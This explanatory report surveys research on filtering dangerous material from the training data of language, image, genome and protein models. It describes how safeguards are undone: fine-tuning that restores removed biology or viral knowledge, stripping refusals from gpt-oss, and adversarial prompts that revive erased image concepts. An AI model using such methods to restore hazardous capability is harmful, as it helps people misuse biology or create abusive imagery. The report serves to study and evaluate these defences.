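The researchers trained each model from scratch, giving it 6.9 billion weights and training it on 550 billion tokens. They trained only until the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments.

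The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to find the answer without seeing the four options side by side. When they could see the options together, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than an unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking. The researchers suspect that models learn general tricks for guessing the answers to multiple-choice questions, which would help even a model that knew no biology. The filtered models' scores on tests of general ability did not fall.

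The filtered models' biology scores rose during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. The researchers also fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, which exposes knowledge that remains hidden after unlearning. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under this training, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change, which is good evidence that those models had never learned the material.

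In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The researchers note that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power and skill to run several thousand more. They think getting the text would be harder. From what WMDP cost, they infer that a good collection for fine-tuning might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time, and that a truly dangerous one would require more of both. But nobody has measured how good the text has to be, and only one person needs to collect it for others to use it.

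### Information supplied in the prompt

The researchers also measured how well the models could use facts they had never learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented this because it impairs a model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from, and a filtered model with circuit breaking added resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either defence alone. No defence they tested withstood a combined attack, in which they fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts.

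Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of content than for others. Earlier studies removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that insulting someone takes no precise knowledge, so a model can do it without training on many insults, whereas a scientific fact may appear in only a few documents. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both sets of results.

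### Anthropic's filter

Eleven days after *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, Anthropic published a similar experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

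of the model's advantage over chance. There was no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, code or prose. The effect is smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model knew so little to begin with that the test could hardly have shown a large one.

Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, did best but was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used it only to double-check documents that a small, specially trained classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge about weapons than one trained without any filter. They think the artificial test documents were too unlike real ones. A developer who picks a filter by its score on such a test could easily pick the wrong one, and would find out only after training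 a model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what their filter had removed.

### Removing words instead of documents

Both studies kept or discarded whole documents, but a dangerous sentence may appear in an otherwise harmless article. Models can learn from such fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

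In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. Their models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show truly dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version of the method, the model could read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the model saw only a blank marker in place of each one.

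The researchers measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with blanked-out tokens was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at unrelated subjects. When asked about everyday health problems, it often produced fluent nonsense, such as saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

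A model trained without text on a subject might fail to recognise questions about it, and so fail to refuse them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model with blanked-out tokens only has to detect words it was never trained on. If so, it should have trouble telling one missing subject from another, and in a further test it did have trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

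### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Every filter misses some documents. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced another approach, which leaves the dangerous text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. During training, each passage produces a gradient, a list of the adjustments that would make the model better at predicting that passage. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen part of the network. The developer can delete that part afterwards.

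Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as dangerous may adjust only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Text of uncertain status may adjust everything.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

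Deleting reserved weights has an advantage over filtering when some of the text on a dangerous subject is unlabelled. Once those weights begin to specialise in the subject, unlabelled text about it tends to use them and mostly adjusts them. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, and a model would have learned from all of them if a filter had missed them. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as many.

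Shilov and colleagues also used SGTM to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. This took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for RMU and 85 million for a filter that removed only articles labelled as biology. A stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, matched SGTM's 92 million. SGTM was therefore about as hard to reverse as the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects, but it reduced computing efficiency by about 5%. Part of its resistance arose because the model was slightly weaker overall. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

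*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the method to several subjects at once. Its model, GRAM, has a main network and a small removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. One training run produces five versions, the main network alone or with any one module, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. A developer could host the version with the virology module for vetted laboratories and publish one without it. The developer would have to delete the module from the published version, because anyone who downloaded the model could turn a disabled module back on.

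With its modules removed, GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models and much better than unlearned ones. But Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens per subject. They describe this as representing a limited adversary, and they expect a more determined one to recover some of the missing capability.

These methods require a new pretraining run, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move dangerous knowledge within a model that has already been trained. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. The developer trains designated experts on dangerous material and trains the original experts on general text without them. The dangerous knowledge already in the original experts is supposed to decay. This decay resembles unlearning, so the finished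 model needs to be tested for whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge, a test that most unlearned models have failed.

### What happens as models get larger

Filtering removes more capability from larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, and Roland and colleagues found the same for filtering and GRAM in models of up to 5 billion weights. Shilov and colleagues found that less unlabelled material leaked into the rest of the network as models grew, though their largest model in that test had only 64 million weights.

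Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to catch up with an unfiltered model, whichever method had removed the medical knowledge. That share fell fastest for RMU. In models with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, while blanking out tokens took 13 times as many.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents from the pretraining data. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also trained the model to predict some of the removed documents worse. The table shows the absolute number of tokens of medical articles, in millions, that each model then needed to be trained on to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

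| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With document filtering, a model nine times as large needed slightly less text to relearn what had been removed. Each token takes about nine times as much computing on the larger model, so the total computing rose about sevenfold, though from a tiny amount. Suppression is the only method in the table whose resistance grew quickly with model size, reaching 20 times that of filtering alone. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens needed to overcome it are about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

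In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, 300 million tokens were not enough. The two studies set very different targets, which probably explains most of the gap. The *Deep Ignorance* models had to answer questions as well as a model trained on 550 billion tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model had to predict medical articles as well as one trained on about 20 billion, and a model can improve at that just by learning how such articles are written. The Wikipedia experiment supports this explanation. Its model had already learned how encyclopedia articles are written, and restoring biology after the narrower filter took 85 million tokens, about 62% of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data. If that proportion held for a large model, someone restoring a subject would need to find much of the text the developer had removed. Nobody has shown that it does. All these experiments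 used models with fewer than 7 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models now have trillions.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI did study a large model, but it could not isolate the effect of filtering as neatly. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it reused GPT-4o's filter to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, specialist data and more than a million dollars of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

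OpenAI wanted to know whether the worst version would reach "High" capability under the company's own rules, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It also wanted to know whether the release would advance what open-weight models could already do.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3, a hosted model, below High. On tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, the trained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that also had a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference,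 and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do and overstates what gpt-oss added. They also warn against relying too much on such comparisons, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them seeming like a large step.

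The study's evidence on filtering is weaker. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had halved the biology data, with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability for which it had not. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". But the comparison mainly tests halving, which still leaves most of the important facts in the training data many times over, whereas a strict filter is meant to remove them all. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out, which would be the most informative test of restoration.

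METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations before the release, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds or its reasons for them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but without the thresholds they can't tell how far either model was from High.

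METR's task was also narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The threat model excluded anyone with more resources, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the new weights. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account, and it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. METR reports that its conclusions did not change.

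### O'Brien's second thoughts

By autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who had led the pretraining and filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, feared that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution. O'Brien (2026) argued in an online post that filtering is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune a model on the missing subject or put the information in the prompt. The experiments had shown both weaknesses a year earlier, but he now thought the paper should have stressed them more.

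O'Brien had also changed his mind about how much the second weakness matters. In 2025 he had reasoned that a model that reads dangerous documents adds little, since an attacker who can search for them could read them too. This made sense for chatbots that answered questions, but makes much less sense for agents that carry out long tasks. O'Brien said that he knows how to program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, a model that has to look up every fact about a dangerous subject could still do most of the labour of a project. He urged open-weight developers to invest at once in ways to stop a model from learning a subject later or reasoning about it in context, which he described as an unsolved scientific problem that scaling up known methods won't fix.

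Some readers doubted the premise. One asked which companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, having seen little about it from open-weight developers. Another argued that companies that advertise filtering tend to publish weak models under the names of strong ones, so little is at stake. O'Brien answered with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which he considered consequential, and suggested that Moonshot might be using a modest reduction in hacking skill as publicity. The second reader expected the downloadable version to be weaker than the one Moonshot had demonstrated. A third reader had become more optimistic about filtering and quoted the British MP Sarah Edwards, who asked at a parliamentary hearing that October why developers need to train models on everything when a public service may want them only for specific tasks.

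O'Brien's post shifts emphasis more than it retracts earlier claims. Filtering still removes knowledge more durably than anything developers have done after training, and it makes that knowledge harder to get for someone who has neither the texts nor the skill to fine-tune a model on them. He expects even this second benefit to shrink as models improve.

### Can a model work out what it never read?

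A reader raised one reason to expect this when O'Brien announced the original results in 2025. The reader asked whether a model that had never read about bombs could still design one from only a description of what the device should do, by reasoning from physics and chemistry. On this view, a developer can prevent the reconstruction only by removing those sciences too or by making the model worse at reasoning, and either would ruin the model for everyone else. The reader conceded that the models of the time were poor at this sort of invention, but that is much less reassuring now.

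The experiments with small models count against the objection. Rathi and Radford's models were trained on plenty of biology and still could not answer medical exam questions. The *Deep Ignorance* models kept their general knowledge and scored near chance on the hazardous topics. However, the models in both studies were weak at reasoning and were tested on specific facts, not on the indirect kind of question the reader had in mind.

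Results from stronger models are less comforting. Gpt-oss, which reasons far better, did about as well at biology as its general ability predicted, despite its reduced biology data. Leaving out the material on cyberattacks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's hacking test by less than ten percentage points. These results could mean that capable models fill the gaps by reasoning, that the filters missed a lot, or that models can learn most of what hacking requires from ordinary programming text. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to filter one subject very thoroughly from a strong reasoning model's training data and then ask the model indirect questions, with no search tool.

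Whether a model can work out what was left out of its training may well depend on the subject. Someone who understands how programs use memory can work out a good deal about how to break one, and can test the attempt by running it. Much of laboratory biology consists of measurements and practical details that had to be discovered by experiment. A model can't recover those by reasoning alone, though it could help a person with a laboratory rediscover them.

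## Image and biological models trained on incomplete data

Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, almost three years before *Deep Ignorance* tested the same approach on biology texts. Makers of biological models have since left out data on dangerous viruses. These specialist models are much smaller than the leading language models, so they cost less to modify, and developers usually publish the weights. Outsiders have therefore had the means and the time to add the missing material back.

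### Stable Diffusion 2.0

An image generator learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. In training, software adds random noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture from a user's caption, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. A separate model, the text encoder, turns the caption into the numbers that guide this process.

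Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blacked out sexual images after the model generated them, but anyone could switch it off. For version 2.0, Stability AI used an automated filter to remove adult images from the training data, according to the release text reprinted by Geek News Central (2022). Fortune (2022) reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic ones. A model that can generate both can combine them into child abuse images, even if its training data contained none. A model trained without sexual images should be much worse at this but still able to illustrate a schoolbook.

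Users complained at once that the new model was worse. Some wrote that the company had "nerfed" (weakened) it, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). Many missed the style of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name they added to prompts to get polished pictures. One user quoted by Creative Bloq believed that Stability AI had thrown out most of the high-quality images. Mostaque replied that the company had not removed artists' work. According to The Decoder, he blamed the lost styles on a new text encoder, which had replaced OpenAI's and responded differently to artists' names.

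But the filter did cause some of the damage, as Stability AI acknowledged when it released version 2.1 about two weeks later, in December 2022. The filter had been so strict that it also discarded many harmless pictures of people. The company trained the model further on data chosen with a looser filter that still removed the most explicit material. This improved the model's pictures of people. The *Deep Ignorance* filter was overcautious too, but losing pictures of people matters more, because many users want to make them and few ask a chatbot about virology. Stability AI had changed the filter and the encoder together in the earlier release, so we can't tell from users' complaints how much of the decline came from each.

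Some users expected the restriction to be temporary. One told others on release day not to panic, because they would soon be able to generate naked celebrities. Creative Bloq pointed out that third parties could train the model on more data and release their own versions, and hobbyists did so. Many other users were unaffected by the omission because they stayed with version 1.5, which Stable Diffusion's developers had released a month earlier with the capability intact.

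### Erasing a concept from a finished image model

Concept erasure is a form of unlearning for image models that makes a finished model stop drawing a particular object, person or artistic style. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham and colleagues (2023) tested seven such methods and found that all of them worked when the prompt named the erased concept directly.

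The researchers then looked for an artificial "word", a set of numbers matching no real word, that would make each model draw the erased concept again. They found one for every method. On average, a separate classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of pictures before this attack and 57.9% after it. For erased people, the figure rose from 8.2% to 67.1%. For erased artists' styles, human raters' average resemblance score rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

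These results suggest that erasure mostly disconnects a concept's name from what the model has learned about it, much as RMU does in language models. They don't prove this in every case, because the same kind of search can also produce an object that is new to the model by combining concepts it has already learned. Some of the recovered pictures may therefore be reconstructions.

SLD, the method that best withstood the attack, steers each image away from unwanted subjects during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. That may suit a hosted service, but anyone who has downloaded the model can turn the steering off. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes later attacks that also threaten hosted services, because they use only text prompts. One of them finds its prompts without any access to the image generator.

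### DeepNude and 35,000 deepfake models

In June 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion, an anonymous developer released DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic fake nude. The developer withdrew it within days, after journalists reported on it, and said people were too likely to misuse it. But some customers who had already downloaded the program shared copies, and other developers soon built imitations.

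Open-weight image generators later made it easy to build a tool for targeting one particular person. A hobbyist fine-tunes a general model on pictures of someone and publishes the variant, which can draw that person in any scene. The Oxford Internet Institute study *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of this kind, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. People had downloaded them just under 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers examined more than 2,000 of the variants closely, and 96% of those depicted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers.

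Many variants have descriptions indicating that their makers intended them for sexual images, but some have other uses. Download counts don't show how many images people made, but the researchers think they found only a fraction of the variants that exist.

Filtering sexual images out of a general model's training data can't prevent this kind of variant, because the hobbyist supplies the victim's likeness. Filtering can only make the general model bad at drawing nudity, and another hobbyist can fix that for everyone by sharing a corrected version.

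Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in fake sexual images or whose names were associated with such images. That is about one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight of the 50, all women, had fake images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a "nudifier" app next to the politician's biography or portrait. For most of the rest, only traces remained in search results, sometimes from sites that the authorities had already seized.

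### The EU ban on nudification apps

Shultz and colleagues argued that European rules applied only after the harm and relied on victims to find and report the images. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on the tools. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

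Nobody may put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to make such images. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a general image generator is also illegal if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The preamble lists "data cleaning" among the possible precautions, alongside refusal training and filters on prompts and pictures. A provider may therefore leave sexual images out of the training data but does not have to. The ban doesn't cover nude pictures of people who don't exist.

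Providers must allow for foreseeable ways around their precautions "without significant technical modification", a phrase that matters a great deal for open-weight models. A filter that users can switch off would probably fail this test. A model would probably pass if somebody had to retrain it before it could draw nudity, even though thousands of people could then use the retrained copy without modifying anything. A hobbyist who publishes a copy for making non-consensual images would be releasing a system with a banned purpose. The ban also forbids deployers, the law's term for those who use a system, from bypassing the safeguards of a lawful generator to make such images.

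Shultz and colleagues wanted the rules to cover both the misuse of open-weight models and the pages that lead people to nudifier apps. The preamble partly addresses the misuse of open-weight models. Providers are expected to respond to reported circumvention, but open-source distribution can affect how much they must do. It is still unclear what a provider could do about copies it no longer controls. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

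Early enforcement targets the places where people find nudification apps. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. App stores are often the main route to these apps. This approach makes sense if most users are unskilled, because a person who needs an app store is unlikely to retrain an image generator.

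### What genome and protein models predict

Biological models learn from sequences instead of captioned pictures. A genome is a long string written in four chemical letters, and the genome model Evo 2 predicts the next letter from the ones before it. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares this with how a language model predicts the next word. The non-profit Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025 with the chip maker NVIDIA and several universities. The model learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes it as the largest fully open biological AI model at its release.

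ESM3 is a model of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. During training, software hides parts of a chain, and the model learns to fill them in and to connect a protein's sequence with its shape and function. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports that ESM3's makers used it to design a fluorescent protein that glowed in the laboratory, though it was only 58% identical to the closest known fluorescent protein.

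The predictions are useful because evolution tends to weed out harmful changes, so a mutation that makes a sequence very improbable under the model is more likely to be harmful. A doctor could use such a prediction to judge whether a patient's mutation matters. Predictions about viral mutations could help vaccine designers prepare for new variants, but they could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

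The developers of both models therefore left some data out of the published versions. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, because they did not want to spread "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the developers of ESM3 removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins from the open version. They also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

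### How much the exclusions weakened the models

Leaving the viruses out of Evo 2's training data made the model worse at predicting human viral sequences and the effects of changes in them, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. The open version of ESM3 also became substantially worse at judging mutations in viral proteins, but hardly worse at judging those in other proteins. There was no copy of Evo 2 trained on the complete data to show how much capability its developers had given up.

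In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, following the design of ESM-2, an older relative of ESM3. At each size, they trained one model on the full dataset and others without viral proteins. They then compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

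The largest unfiltered model's average score on viral proteins was 0.196 higher than the smallest's. Among models trained without viral data, the difference was only 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the differences were almost identical, at 0.232 for the unfiltered models and 0.231 for the filtered ones. As with language models, filtering lowered the scores of large models more, mainly because large unfiltered models scored higher to begin with.

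Most of the measured loss came from one family of viruses, the one on which the unfiltered models performed best. For most other families, the tests included too few measurements to establish any loss. The average therefore makes the filter's effect look more even across families than it was. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for less time than the original ESM-2. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when they stopped, so longer training would probably have increased it.

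Other tasks need much less of the missing data. In *ViroBench* (2026), a test of how well genome models sort viruses into groups and identify their hosts, the largest Evo 2 matched or beat some models that specialise in viruses. Another model did well despite being trained on no viral sequences. One possible reason is that the genomes of animals and other hosts contain remnants of ancient viruses, so a model can learn something about viruses from them. However, sorting viruses is very different from designing them, and an ordinary search for similar sequences also did well on some of these tests.

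### Whether fine-tuning reversed the exclusions

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned a mid-sized version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. The model became much better at predicting the sequences it had trained on. It improved only slightly on other human viruses, where its lead over a control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria was not statistically significant.

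The researchers also tested whether the model could recognise mutations that help a virus evade immunity, using a virus that it had not seen. If one mutation has this effect and another does not, a guess ranks the right one higher half the time. The original Evo 2 did no better than that. The fine-tuned version had a score of 0.59, which corresponds to 59%, and a specialised public tool scored 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore gave Evo 2

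(0.59 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 30%

of the specialised tool's advantage over guessing. This isn't the share of the omitted capability that returned, because nobody knows what Evo 2 would have scored with the viruses left in.

Black and colleagues call the recovery partial. They had to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could process at once, which may have made it look weaker than it could be, though people with bad intentions might face the same limits. They tested only prediction, not whether the model could generate viral sequences. They also doubt that average accuracy is the right measure of danger. A model that usually fails would be too unreliable for designing vaccines, but it might still be enough for misuse if it occasionally produces something that works.

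A second study, Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. It also found signs that the filtered models already contained some information relevant to misuse.

Those studies took specialist skill. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports that Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the main result of Black and colleagues over a weekend with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The computing and the agent cost about $760, and the agent never refused. Again, the improvement on viruses outside the training set was not statistically significant. Lukosiute could draw on published work that had not been available for the first study, and an AI engineer is not a typical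 novice. Still, Righetti and colleagues think that the agent did the hard parts, and that safeguards can't rely for much longer on coding being difficult.

They also think the modified Evo 2 most likely poses little risk, because better public models already exist for the worrying tasks. But this suggests that the exclusion offered limited protection, since someone who wanted these predictions could have used one of the better models all along, just as users who disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0 could keep using version 1.5.

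Maiwald and colleagues could measure recovery more exactly because they could compare their filtered models with models trained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing viral proteins brought them back to the level of the unfiltered ones on average, but slightly worsened their performance on other proteins. The computing cost rose with model size, from roughly $14 for a model with 650 million weights to less than $80 for the largest, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. These figures exclude the cost of finding the data, which is low here because most of it is public. The researchers stress that their tests measure knowledge of viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and they withheld the models, data and fine-tuning code.

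Even the heaviest fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* would cost only an estimated $50 or so in computing. Its language models still had not caught up after fine-tuning, whereas the protein models had. This may be because a protein model has a narrower subject to relearn and the missing data comes in exactly the form the model trains on.

Before release, developers could train their own models on the missing data to measure how much of an omitted capability comes back. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluators should account for capabilities regained this way. But few developers test for misuse at all. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases come with biosecurity tests, though the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3 ran some.

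### Controlling the data instead of the model

If fine-tuning is cheap and coding agents can do it, the missing data may be the only thing that is still hard to get for someone restoring a capability. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. When they left out only certain families of viruses, the model got worse mainly at those families. It could not make up for the missing data by generalizing from related viruses, at least at the sizes they tested. A model without access to data about a family of viruses, before or after release, might therefore remain poor at predicting it.

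Data can also cost far more than training. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The collection of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. Coding agents can lower the cost of training much more easily than the cost of data, although they can help with data by gathering public results now scattered across many articles.

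Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, propose that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorts such data into five levels. At the stricter levels, researchers would have to prove their identity and get approval for a particular use. More than 100 researchers had already called for controls on data to keep AI from helping to develop biological weapons.

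These controls would do little about data that is already public, including the viral sequences that the fine-tuning experiments used. They would matter most for new measurements of how changes in a virus affect people, which laboratories may produce in much larger amounts as AI companies and drug makers look for training data. Dangerous models may not need such data. Some may do well on small datasets, and Righetti and colleagues expect the need to vary between biological problems.

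The main objection is that vaccine and drug researchers need the same data, sometimes urgently. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who finds the proposal compelling asks how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic, when scientists around the world needed data on the new virus before anyone could have vetted them all. A few weeks' wait for approval is a minor nuisance for most research, but in an outbreak it could delay a vaccine. The controls would therefore need a way to quickly give access to people who hadn't been vetted.

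## Released language models with hacking skill cut back

Controls on pathogen data could work because laboratory measurements are in particular files, and a model that isn't trained on those files can't easily predict their contents. But a developer could delete every article about cyberattacks from the training data and still end up with a model that is good at hacking, because much of what an attacker does is ordinary programming.

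To break into a program, an attacker reads its code and looks for a mistake, such as a form that accepts more text than the program has memory for. The attacker then writes an input that triggers the mistake and revises that input until the program runs the attacker's commands instead of just crashing. Fixing bugs also involves reading code, looking for mistakes, triggering them and trying again, so a filter that removed everything useful to an attacker would leave a model that couldn't program.

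Models also learn this kind of skill by practice. In reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining, a model attempts tasks in a practice environment, such as a copy of a faulty program. Software scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. A developer can leave out the environments that reward breaking into systems. But a model also learns skills useful for hacking, such as testing a guess or following up an odd error message, when it practices repairing ordinary software, and no developer would give up that practice.

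### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, on 16 April 2026, according to Bathgate's *'We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities'*. The title quotes Anthropic's announcement and refers to trying to reduce the model's hacking ability while leaving its other abilities alone. A week earlier, Anthropic had said it would limit the release of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and test new safeguards first on weaker models, of which Opus 4.7 was the first. Opus 4.7 came with filters that block requests for prohibited or high-risk hacking, and security professionals could apply to a Cyber Verification Program to use it for legitimate work.

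Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it tried to reduce the skill, and the scores show little effect. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The 0.7-point drop could easily be an accident, since Opus 4.7 also scored 4.4 points lower than Opus 4.6 on a test of web research, which Anthropic had no obvious reason to weaken. But Opus 4.7 was a notably better programmer than Opus 4.6, so its hacking score might have risen without the experiment, in which case the reduction was larger than 0.7 points. Finding out would require testing a copy trained without the experiment.

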